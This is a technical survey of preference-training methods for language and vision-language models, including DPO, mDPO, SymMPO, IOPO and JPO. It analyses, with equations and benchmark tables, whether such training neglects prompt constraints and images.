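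It is hard to tell what the lower RewardBench score implies for constraints, because the experiment did not separately measure compliance with the added instructions. The reward model could have learned to apply them well while getting worse at judging other prompts, or it could have done badly at both. The Meta and New York University experiment with length limits did measure compliance, and ordinary DPO on such pairs worked well there. So the lower score isn't good evidence that the ordinary loss fails on crossed pairs.

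The gains were larger on standard data. RewardBench accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.82 for a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 0.66 to 0.75 for a 7-billion-parameter model. RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs containing responses to other prompts, reached 0.77 and 0.70 respectively. These differences are much larger than the variation between three repeated runs.

Better reward models also led to better language models. In DPO runs with the different reward models, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, rose from 30.5% to 40.6%. With RRM it was 39.5%, so the two remedies were about equally good at this stage.

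These results suggest that ordinary training puts too much weight on $f$, but a focus on difficult examples could also explain them, and that might help even if the prompt played no role. If a model's gaps barely change with the prompt, pairs with a small prompt-free gap are mostly the pairs with a small total gap, which the model hasn't yet learned to rank.

### Mathematics: a missing question and a wrong one

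Reward models for mathematics show that a model can do well without the prompt and still use it when it is there. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several solutions to each problem and a reward model pick one. They then repeated the selection with the question removed, and again with a question from a different problem.

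The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. The Qwen rows use the best of 16 solutions, and the Llama rows the best of 8. "Outcome" models judge a whole solution, and "process" models also learn from labels on individual steps.

| Solution writer and reward model | No selection | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
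| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama 8B outcome model | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama 8B process model | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

For the Qwen solutions, removing the question reduced the gain from selection by at most 0.4 points, but that gain was only two or three points to begin with. The Llama rows are more informative because selection helped more. The outcome model added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so about 70% of the benefit remained. With the wrong question, selection was slightly worse than no selection.

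In another test, Xu and colleagues replaced only the numbers in a question with random ones. This changed the reward scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They conclude that the scores depend partly on whether the solution is consistent with the question, but mostly on whether the solution is internally coherent.

However, a change in scores doesn't always change which solution wins. If new numbers lower every solution's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Xu and colleagues report only how far scores moved when the numbers changed, which doesn't separate these shared shifts from changes in ranking. The results for wrong questions are stronger evidence because they show that the choice of solution became worse.

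The small effect of removing the question may also be specific to mathematics, where a solution often repeats the question's numbers and an arithmetic slip is visible without the question. But a 40-word description of Lisbon doesn't show whether the prompt set a maximum of 50 words or a minimum of 150, so a reward model without the prompt couldn't judge whether the description complied.

These reward models also learned to predict whether each solution was labeled correct or incorrect, rather than learning from preference pairs. With a single response there is no subtraction, so $g$ doesn't cancel, and the derivation above doesn't apply directly. A model can still take a similar shortcut if the solution alone usually reveals the label. Xu and colleagues' results do show that a reward model can be sensitive to small details of a prompt, such as a number, while depending very little on the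 prompt for its usual success.

### Rewarding responses that reveal the prompt

Another remedy is to add a separate measure of how well the response fits the prompt to the training. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that if a response addresses a prompt, it should be possible to work out from the response what the prompt was about.

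They collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, one from an existing dataset and three from different language models. They then trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the response. The four responses share the prompt's intent but differ in style, so a decoder that has to work for all of them should learn to disregard style. The decoder's prediction error is the score, and a lower error means a closer fit between response and prompt.

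During reward training, they add the difference between the two errors to the margin inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the errors for the winner and the loser, and $k$ sets the strength of the effect. If the winner fits the prompt better, $s_w - s_l$ is negative, so the reward model has to learn a wider gap to reach the same loss. If the winner fits worse, the model learns less from that pair. This gives extra weight to pairs where fit and human preference agree.

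To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite preferred responses to be longer or more flattering. The decoder's error was lower for the original than for the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But it was lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the score adds information that the human labels don't contain.

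It also suggests that the score is weak on constraints. Both Lisbon texts make it easy to guess that the prompt asked for a description of Lisbon, but they may give the decoder little information about the word limit. The score seems to measure whether a response is on topic, which is only part of $h$.

The effect on reward models was positive but uneven. The table shows RewardBench accuracy, with the overall figure weighted by the number of pairs in each category. Both models are versions of Google's Gemma 2.

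| Model and training | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, ordinary | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 72.46 |
| 2B, RRM | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
| 2B, Lu and colleagues | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 74.54 |
| 9B, ordinary | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
| 9B, RRM | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
| 9B, Lu and colleagues | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |

The 9B model's score rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, which the paper's abstract reports as the result for both sizes together. The 2B model gained about two points and finished behind RRM. Safety accuracy fell at both sizes, probably because a good refusal is meant not to follow the prompt. Lu and colleagues tried to limit this by switching off the extra term when the winner's error was much higher than the loser's.

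A smaller test bears more directly on whether ordinary training neglects the prompt. Lu and colleagues lengthened helpful responses in two ways, one of which also let the text drift slightly off topic. The ordinary 9B reward model, which got 83% of RewardBench pairs right, scored the on-topic version higher only 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. The model trained with the extra term did so 64.2% of the time.

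### From reward models to DPO

DPO uses the same loss on the same kind of pairs, so the algebra of the shortcut carries over. A DPO-trained model can fit the data through $f$ alone, but the consequences differ because the reward acts on top of a reference model. If $h$ is zero, the result is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{f(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{f(y')/\beta}}$$

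A reward model that has learned only $f$ ranks responses the same way for every prompt. The output of the language model in this formula still depends on the prompt, because the reference model's output does. Training has multiplied the odds of certain responses by the same factor for every prompt.

Suppose the reference model picks the right one of the two Lisbon texts 80% of the time under either prompt. DPO then teaches it an $f$ that favours the longer text by 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of the longer text by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The model now picks the right text 97% of the time under $x_2$ but only 35% of the time under $x_1$. The odds of choosing the short text are still 16 times higher under $x_1$ than under $x_2$, as before training, so DPO has shifted the model towards longer text without making it more responsive to the limit.

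Reinforcement learning with a reward model that has learned only $f$ leads to the same formula, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. The problem would also explain why DPO on ordinary pairs didn't help Llama 2 70B keep to length limits.

The measurements don't transfer as well as the algebra. Mao and colleagues left DPO out of their analysis because its implicit reward can be very unstable when a response doesn't belong to the prompt. If the prompt asks for a cake recipe and the response describes Lisbon, for example, both of the probabilities that the reward compares are tiny. Prompts that differ only in a word limit should cause less instability, since both Lisbon texts are plausible answers to either prompt. Swapping such prompts would also test constraints better than using a random prompt.

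RewardBench scores also can't establish whether DPO teaches a model to ignore the prompt, because they measure how well a model ranks finished responses. A DPO-trained model has to write a response, and it may fail at that even if it ranks correctly. A more direct test is to remove part of the prompt during preference training and see whether the trained model gets worse, as researchers have done with models that answer questions about images.

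## A test with images: training that works as well with part of the prompt removed

If preference training neglects part of the prompt, deleting that part from the training data should make little difference to the trained model. This is easy to test with a vision-language model, which is a language model with an added encoder that turns a picture into vectors the language model reads alongside the text. Its prompt consists of an image and a question, so a researcher can remove the image and leave the question and both responses unchanged. The image should also matter a great deal, because developers use preference training on these models largely to reduce hallucinations, such as descriptions of objects that aren't in the picture.

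### Preference training without the pictures

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. They trained it with ordinary DPO on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 96 questions about images on a scale from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

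The similar scores mean less than they seem to, because ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, and two runs that both learn very little will also end up with similar scores. After DPO on the same data, the score of a larger model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, fell from 2.19 to 2.14, and its hallucination rate rose from 57% to 65%.

Later experiments with reinforcement learning found the same effect in settings where training helps much more. They reward correct final answers instead of using preference pairs, so they test the general idea and not DPO itself. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems. Training with real images raised its accuracy by 23.8 points from 17.5%. Training with a plain grey canvas in place of every image raised it by 12.5 points, about half as much. A 7-billion-parameter model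 trained with grey canvases kept 78% of the gain from real images.

*SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced such gains to the text. The researchers blacked out every image in the training problems and deleted some or all of the text. One model still gained 26.6 points on MathVerse, a visual mathematics test, with a quarter of the text deleted, but its gain was close to zero with all of the text deleted.

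A model trained without images can still rely on them later. When Ye and colleagues removed the images from the test, no version of their 3-billion-parameter model gained more than five points. The models had learned something from text alone that helped only when the image was present. This fits the earlier formula for DPO, in which a model that learns only a prompt-free reward keeps the reference model's sensitivity to the prompt. The experiment by Wang and colleagues is therefore evidence that images contributed little to training, but the trained model may still use them when it answers.

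The effect also depends on the data. Ye and colleagues built pairs of plots of labelled points. They asked the same question about both plots in a pair, but usually moved one point so that the answer changed. When the answer changed, no single answer was right for both plots, much as no prompt-free reward can fit crossed pairs. Standard reinforcement learning on these plots raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, denser plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey canvases produced almost none of this improvement.

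### Comparing images as well as responses

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a comparison between images. Suppose a photograph shows a yellow tram in Lisbon, and the preferred response mentions the tram. The method takes a random crop covering less than 20% of the photograph, which might show only cobblestones. It keeps the question and the preferred response, and trains the model to give that response a higher implicit reward with the full photograph than with the crop:

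$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)}\right)$$

Here $m_w$ is the full image, $m_l$ is the crop and $q$ is the question. The same response appears on both sides, so any prompt-free reward cancels, and a general preference for long or confident text can't lower this loss.

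The model may still find an easy way to lower the loss, such as recognising crops without learning what the full picture shows, so the choice of rejected image matters. Wang and colleagues got an MMHalBench score of 2.96 when the rejected image was a crop and 2.81 when it was an unrelated image. They suggest that unrelated images are too easy to tell apart from the original.

The other addition is an anchor, which deals with a weakness of DPO mentioned earlier: the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, halving the winner's probability and cutting the loser's to a twentieth lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.58. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) links this to the cancellation of $Z(x)$, since the loss then contains little information about how likely either response should be overall. The anchor is an extra loss on the winner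 alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \delta\right)$$

With $\delta = 0$, the default, this pushes the model to make the winner likelier than the reference model does.

The table shows the effect of each addition on Bunny. In Object HalBench, models describe images in detail, and the last column gives the percentage of responses that mention an object that isn't in the image.

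| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, % of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 0.58 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 0.53 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 0.48 | 34.3 |
| mDPO (both) | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0 |

The image comparison helps more than the anchor, but on MMHalBench the two together add 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. One possible reason is that the image comparison has the same weakness as DPO. The model can lower the response's probability with both images, as long as the drop is larger with the crop. The anchor discourages this.

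About half of the improvement over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of its eight question types, in which the question makes a false claim about the image. Scores on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model that relies on the text will tend to accept the false claim, so better use of the image should help most on these questions.

On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, 37.7% of responses contained hallucinations with mDPO, compared with 58.9% with DPO. But the model also mentioned a smaller share of the objects in the image, 67.4% compared with 74.1%, so some of the reduction in errors may come from saying less. The gain from mDPO was smaller for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which scored 2.39 on MMHalBench.

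*PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) refined the choice of rejected image. It made 30 copies of each picture, masked a random 9% of each copy, and kept the one least similar to the original according to an image encoder. With LLaVA-v1.5-7B this scored 3.03 on MMHalBench, compared with 2.69 for crops. The score fell to 2.81 without the image comparison and to 2.44 without the response comparison, so comparing responses helped more. The share of objects mentioned on AMBER fell again, from 51.0% before training to 46.7%.

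### The term that no longer cancels

DPO can leave out $\log Z$ because both responses have the same prompt. The image comparison in mDPO uses two different prompts, and Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that mDPO and similar methods leave the term out anyway. If $u$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the Bradley-Terry model gives

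$$-\log \sigma(u + c), \qquad c = \beta \log Z(m_w, q) - \beta \log Z(m_l, q)$$

whereas mDPO sets $c$ to zero for every pair. Liu and colleagues treat $c$ as fixed during training, so leaving it out changes how strongly each pair affects the model but not the direction. At the start of training, when $u$ is zero, mDPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The correct weight would be 0.27 if $c$ were 1, and 0.73 if it were −1.

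The omission amounts to assuming that the correct reward is the one whose $Z$ is 1 for every prompt, since the mDPO loss is exact for that reward. In DPO, that reward can be chosen from any family of equivalent ones, but input preferences distinguish between them, so in mDPO the choice is an assumption.

It is less clear that the assumption does any harm. The method always labels the full image as better than the crop, and nobody measured how often people prefer it, so there is no observed choice probability for the missing term to help explain.

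Liu and colleagues' alternative, SymMPO, compares only responses to the same image, so the $Z$ terms cancel within each comparison. For each image, they found a similar one in the dataset and generated a good response to the same question about it. The response that matches the image should win each comparison, so the data consists of crossed pairs whose prompts differ in the image. SymMPO also includes ordinary DPO pairs, an anchor, and a small penalty for unequal margins under the two images.

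They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on the same 21,400 image-question pairs:

| Training | MMHalBench score | AMBER accuracy, % | Object HalBench, % of responses with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 | 71.8 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 2.44 | 71.3 | 12.9 |
| mDPO | 2.71 | 80.6 | 19.9 |
| SymMPO | 2.89 | 82.6 | 19.5 |

SymMPO did slightly better than mDPO throughout. However, its loss also uses the good response written for the second image, which mDPO's loss doesn't, so the cancelled term may not be the reason for the improvement. Ordinary DPO had the fewest hallucinations on Object HalBench, and the same was true for a 13-billion-parameter model.

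In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) later found almost no difference between mDPO and a version of SymMPO without the ordinary DPO pairs. They retested both methods using two newer models and two datasets. Averaged over five benchmarks, the two methods were never more than 0.18 points apart, and each was ahead in two of the four comparisons. Both beat DPO every time, by 0.05 to 1.71 points.

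The anchor may explain much of that advantage. Deng and colleagues' own method beat DPO by 2.95 points in one setting, and removing its anchors reduced that lead by 2.2 points. In the original mDPO experiments, however, the image comparison mattered more than the anchor.

Deng and colleagues also tried to measure the harm from the uncancelled term. They replaced DPO's comparison of responses with a comparison of images, and the average score fell by 1.97 points on one dataset and 0.56 on the other. They attribute the drop to the mismatch in $Z$, but the new version also no longer compared responses. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that removing the response comparison could explain the drop by itself. Their loss has no reference model, and so no $Z$ term of this kind, yet it also did much worse without that comparison.

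Some later methods keep the image comparison as it is, including *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses several rejected images. *BTS* (2026) describes a way to avoid the problem without a second image. The model answers the question without seeing the image, and its answer becomes the losing response. Both responses then share the full prompt, so $Z$ cancels, and the losing response is what the model would write if it ignored the image.

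### From images to written constraints

Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO may also neglect parts of other multi-part prompts, but they tested only images. A text-only model has no separate encoder whose output it could learn to ignore. A constraint is a few words, and the same network processes them and the rest of the prompt. The results with images are therefore weak evidence that a model will ignore a constraint such as "at most 50 words".

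However, a model may neglect a constraint more easily than an image during training, because a constraint often has less influence on which response is better. When both responses meet a word limit, for example, deleting the limit from the prompt would change little about what the model learns from DPO.

A text version of the no-image test would remove the constraints from the training prompts, keep the labels, and measure how well the trained model follows constraints. The result would depend heavily on which preference pairs were used. Deleting the length limits from the Meta and New York University data would leave many pairs with contradictory labels, so training would be very unlikely to reproduce the large fall in violations. With ordinary preference pairs, the deletion might make no difference.

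One of Deng and colleagues' experiments tests something closer to a written constraint. They put two images in the same prompt and added a sentence such as "respond based on the first image", so that a few words determined which of two responses was right. Comparing the two responses under the same sentence worked better than comparing one response under the two sentences. The difference was smaller than when they swapped the images, possibly because changing a sentence changes the model's output less. A word limit can change the output a lot, so the uncancelled term could matter more when the prompts differ in length limits.

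## Comparing prompts as well as responses

mDPO compares two images while keeping the response fixed, which leaves a difference in $\log Z$ that nothing cancels. IOPO (Input-Output Preference Optimization) does the same kind of thing with written prompts, but it compares two prompts and two responses in one step, and the term disappears. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and presented the method at the ACL conference in 2025, argue that if a model only sees different responses to one prompt, it is "challenging to efficiently perceive the fine-grained constraints" in that prompt. When a prompt has five constraints and one response wins, the label doesn't show which constraint mattered. A second prompt that differs in only one of them gives a much better clue.

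### Building the second prompt

Zhang and colleagues first built a dataset called TRACE. They had a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, add constraints to simple public instructions, using a list of 26 kinds of constraint in five groups: content, situation, style, format and examples. The same model wrote a response to each prompt and scored how well it followed the constraints, and they kept only responses with a perfect 10. This left 119,345 training prompts with an average of 4.4 constraints each and a maximum of 15. Human annotators checked the 1,042 prompts in the test set, but nobody checked the training prompts by hand because of the cost.

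IOPO needs a second prompt and response for each training example. Qwen2-72B-Instruct creates the second prompt, $x_2$, by adding, deleting or revising some of the constraints in the first prompt, $x_1$, with instructions to make the first response, $y_1$, break the new set. The model then writes a response to $x_2$, called $y_2$, that again has to get a perfect score. Finally, the model checks whether the four combinations of prompt and response make sense together.

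Revising a constraint can produce true crossed pairs, as when "at most 50 words" becomes "at least 150 words", but adding or deleting one normally can't. Suppose $x_2$ keeps the 50-word limit and also asks for a mention of the trams. Any response that meets all of $x_2$'s constraints also meets $x_1$'s, so $y_2$ is a good answer to both prompts. If $x_2$ instead drops the limit, $y_1$ still meets all the remaining constraints. Such examples can still be useful to IOPO, because its loss only requires the matching combinations to be better in total.

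### One margin from four rewards

Write $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the implicit rewards of the four combinations:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $a$ | $b$ |
| $x_2$ | $c$ | $d$ |

Zhang and colleagues treat the two matching combinations as one group and the two mismatched ones as another. They add up the rewards in each group and apply the Bradley-Terry model to the totals:

$$P(\text{matched} \succ \text{mismatched}) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2) - r(x_1,y_2) - r(x_2,y_1)\big)$$

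Replacing each reward with DPO's expression for it adds $\beta \log Z(x_1) + \beta \log Z(x_2)$ to both totals, so these terms cancel. The paper writes what remains as half the sum of two terms, each of which contains one comparison of responses and one of prompts:

$$\Pi_1 = (a-b) + (a-c), \qquad \Pi_2 = (d-c) + (d-b)$$

Half their sum is simply $a + d - b - c$, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IOPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(a + d - b - c)\big]$$

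The Lisbon example shows what this margin measures. Suppose any answer to $x_1$ gets 5 points just for the prompt, the 180-word text gets 2 points under any prompt, and a text that fits its prompt gets 1 point:

| | $y_1$, 40 words | $y_2$, 180 words |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, at most 50 words | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 |
| $x_2$, at least 150 words | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |

The margin is $6 + 3 - 7 - 0 = 2$. The 5 points for the prompt and the 2 points for the longer text are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave only the 2 points for fit. Implicit rewards also subtract $\beta \log Z(x_1)$ from both numbers in the top row and $\beta \log Z(x_2)$ from both in the bottom row, and these terms cancel in the same way.

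Grouping the four terms by prompt gives the two ordinary DPO margins, $(a-b) + (d-c) = -1 + 3$. Grouping them by response gives two input preferences, $(a-c) + (d-b) = 6 - 4$. Both sums equal 2, so when the margin includes all four combinations, comparing prompts adds nothing to comparing responses under both prompts. IOPO's loss differs from DPO's on the same two pairs only because IOPO adds the margins before applying the sigmoid.

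Suppose a reader judges the two prompts independently, and we exclude the cases in which the same text wins both times. Adding first then gives the chance that each text wins under its own prompt rather than under the other one. A general preference for long text mostly makes the long text win both times, and the loss excludes those cases.

The drawback is that the loss can't correct such a preference either. In the example, the loss is only 0.13, although the reward still ranks the 180-word text above the 40-word one when the prompt asks for at most 50 words. Ordinary DPO on the same two pairs would have a total loss of 1.36, nearly all of it from that mistake. IOPO can fix the ranking only by making fit worth more than 2 points, and by then its loss is below 0.02, which leaves little to drive further learning.

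### Results on constraints

Zhang and colleagues trained two models on TRACE, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested them on TRACE's own test set and on three other benchmarks: IFEval, CFBench and ComplexBench. For TRACE, GPT-4o scored each constraint from 0 to 10, and a response passed only if every constraint got a 10. The table shows percentages:

| Model and training | TRACE, one constraint | TRACE, several constraints | IFEval, strict | CFBench, instructions satisfied | ComplexBench |
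|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, no further training | 72.5 | 54.5 | 51.6 | 39.1 | 68.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.0 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 68.2 |
| PPO | 77.0 | 57.7 | 51.4 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| DPO | 79.0 | 67.2 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| IOPO | 82.0 | 68.9 | 59.9 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 67.5 | 52.9 | 74.3 | 35.7 | 63.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.5 | 62.9 | 71.0 | 43.2 | 68.2 |
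| PPO | 75.0 | 57.3 | 69.9 | 40.9 | 68.1 |
| DPO | 79.0 | 69.2 | 71.5 | 48.1 | 70.8 |
| IOPO | 81.5 | 70.7 | 78.2 | 49.9 | 71.8 |

IOPO scored highest in every setting, but its lead over DPO was mostly small. On TRACE prompts with several constraints, the lead was 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama, or about 14 and 13 prompts out of 842. Zhang and colleagues report one score for each setting, without repeated runs or error bars, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

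The IFEval results are stronger. IOPO passed about 39 more prompts than DPO with Qwen and 36 more with Llama. Programs score IFEval, so the leniency that Harada and colleagues measured in GPT-4o can't explain the difference. SimPO and ORPO, two relatives of DPO, scored within a point of DPO for both models.

For Llama, however, much of IOPO's lead arises because every other kind of training on TRACE lowered the model's IFEval score, which was already 74.3 without training. IOPO improved on the untrained model by 3.9 points, compared with 8.3 for Qwen.

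The DPO baseline also used different data. Its losing responses came from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which had instructions to write a worse answer to the same prompt, so the table compares two datasets as well as two losses. (DPO still trailed IOPO when Zhang and colleagues trained it on IOPO's own prompts and responses.)

Both models also date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much a newer or larger model would gain.

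IOPO takes about twice as much memory as DPO because it processes four combinations of prompt and response instead of two. Training took 34.3 hours, compared with 26.3 for DPO and 14.5 for supervised fine-tuning. The finished model runs at the same speed whichever method produced it.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that uses fewer resources. It keeps only $\Pi_1$, so the margin is $2a - b - c$. It uses about 1.5 times as much memory as DPO. Its average score was 2.03 points above DPO's and 0.48 below full IOPO's.

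This is a bit surprising, because the margin that takes less compute loses the cancellation. In the Lisbon example it equals $12 - 7 - 0 = 5$. The prompt contributes 5, the general preference for the longer text contributes $-2$, and fit contributes only 2. If this version does almost as well, exact cancellation probably isn't the main reason for IOPO's gains.

### Comparing answers to unrelated prompts

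IOPO's two prompts are nearly the same, but in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) compared responses to completely different prompts, asking annotators which response better answered its own prompt. In one example, a user asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and the response suggests dry skin and a bath. Another user asks for a chili recipe, and the response claims to have no cooking experience. The annotators preferred the answer about the dog. Ordinary comparisons don't rank these two responses against each other, because each was compared only with another response to the same prompt, and lost.

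Annotators could usually make these judgements. When both responses had won their ordinary comparisons, or both had lost, annotators picked one of them 71% of the time and called the rest ties. But when one had won and the other had lost, they did not prefer the earlier winner in 48% of cases, which is possible because a response can win an ordinary comparison just because the other response was worse.

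Bansal and colleagues' training method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), replaces the probability of a response given its prompt with the probability of the prompt and response together. The margin becomes

$$\left(h_w + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)}\right) - \left(h_l + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)}\right)$$

where $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the prompts of the winner and the loser, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the usual implicit rewards. If the prompts are the same, the extra terms cancel and the loss is DPO's.

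These extra terms can do the job of the missing $\log Z$. Imagine that the model wrote the prompts as well as the responses, and that the penalised objective applied to both. The best model would multiply the reference probability of each prompt-response pair by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divide by a single constant $Z$. Summing over the responses to one prompt gives

$$\pi(x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\frac{Z(x)}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z$$

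The constant is the same for every prompt, so it cancels in the margin and leaves exactly the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms needed to compare across prompts. But training can now lower the loss by making the winners' prompts more likely, which doesn't directly help a model that only has to answer them.

JPO also leaves the shortcut open, as ordinary pairs do, because each response appears under only one prompt and a prompt-free reward doesn't cancel.

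JPO outperformed DPO in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, though these didn't test constraints. They trained Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and to answer general requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the preferences and also judged the trained models' responses against reference answers. Averaged over three training runs, JPO won 72.9% of the time on summaries and 75.0% on requests, compared with 67.7% and 71.7% for DPO.

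JPO was trained on both the ordinary comparisons and the new ones, about twice as much data as DPO. The extra data doesn't seem to explain its advantage, at least for summaries. JPO scored 71.9% when trained on an even mix of the two kinds with the same total size as DPO's data.

Reward models can learn from comparisons between responses to different prompts without a new loss function, since the Bradley-Terry formula works for any two rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a statistical reason for using these comparisons. Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal in quality, as two responses from the same model to the same prompt often are. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, because some prompts get better answers than others.

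In one example, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies across prompts as much as quality varies among responses to one prompt, and both follow a normal distribution, annotators label 72.5% of pairs from different prompts correctly.

However, some of that extra accuracy may be useless. A label can be easy to get right because one prompt is easier to answer well, which doesn't help choose between responses to either prompt. IOPO's margin removes the part of the reward that reflects how easy a prompt is, whereas a comparison across unrelated prompts includes it.

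Sun and colleagues tested whether the comparisons help anyway. They used an existing reward model in place of annotators to label 40,000 pairs. They then used the new reward models trained on these labels to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and scored the choices with the existing model. Training on comparisons across prompts gave better choices than training on same-prompt pairs, with six language models and two datasets.

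Comparing across prompts helped more when the paired responses to a prompt had similar scores. Sun and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and, in one version, paired the two with middling scores. Reward models trained on those same-prompt pairs were often useless, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. Comparing across prompts made little difference when they paired the best response with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps close to those of the middling pairs, so ordinary data probably has this problem too.

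These labels came from a reward model that scores every response on one scale. People may find it harder to compare a summary with a recipe. Bansal and colleagues expect problems when prompts are very different, and suggest choosing similar ones. IOPO's prompts are very similar because they differ only in a constraint.

Pairs can also be uninformative because the rejected response is too bad. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) traces part of this problem to the prompts. It sorted 1,500 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by quality and sampled several responses to each. Better prompts improved both the best and the worst responses. Vague prompts produced more obviously poor responses, and a model learns little about fine distinctions from pairs in which one of these is rejected.

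### Recognising the same instruction in other words

A model that follows constraints should change its response when a prompt's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. "At most 50 words" and "no more than 50 words" should have the same effect, while "at least 50 words" should have a very different one. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses changes in wording that preserve meaning. Its method compares the vectors that a model computes internally as it processes text, and uses no preferences between responses.

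Each training example consists of an instruction, an input and an output. For instance, the instruction might be to decide whether a sentence is grammatical, and the input would be the sentence. Yan and colleagues pair each example with a copy that has a paraphrased instruction. They also collect examples with the same instruction but a different input and output. If $v$ is the model's vector for the original, $v^+$ for the paraphrased copy and $v_j^-$ for the others, the added loss is

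$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v, v^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v, v^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(v, v_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is set to 0.05. This small value of $\tau$ makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. If the similarity is 0.9 for the paraphrase and 0.8 for a single other example, the fraction is 0.88. Training also keeps the usual loss for predicting the output, so that the model can still generate text.

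The choice of contrasting examples mattered, as did the choice of rejected images in mDPO. Yan and colleagues first tried examples from different tasks. The model could already distinguish these, so the loss fell quickly and robustness hardly improved.

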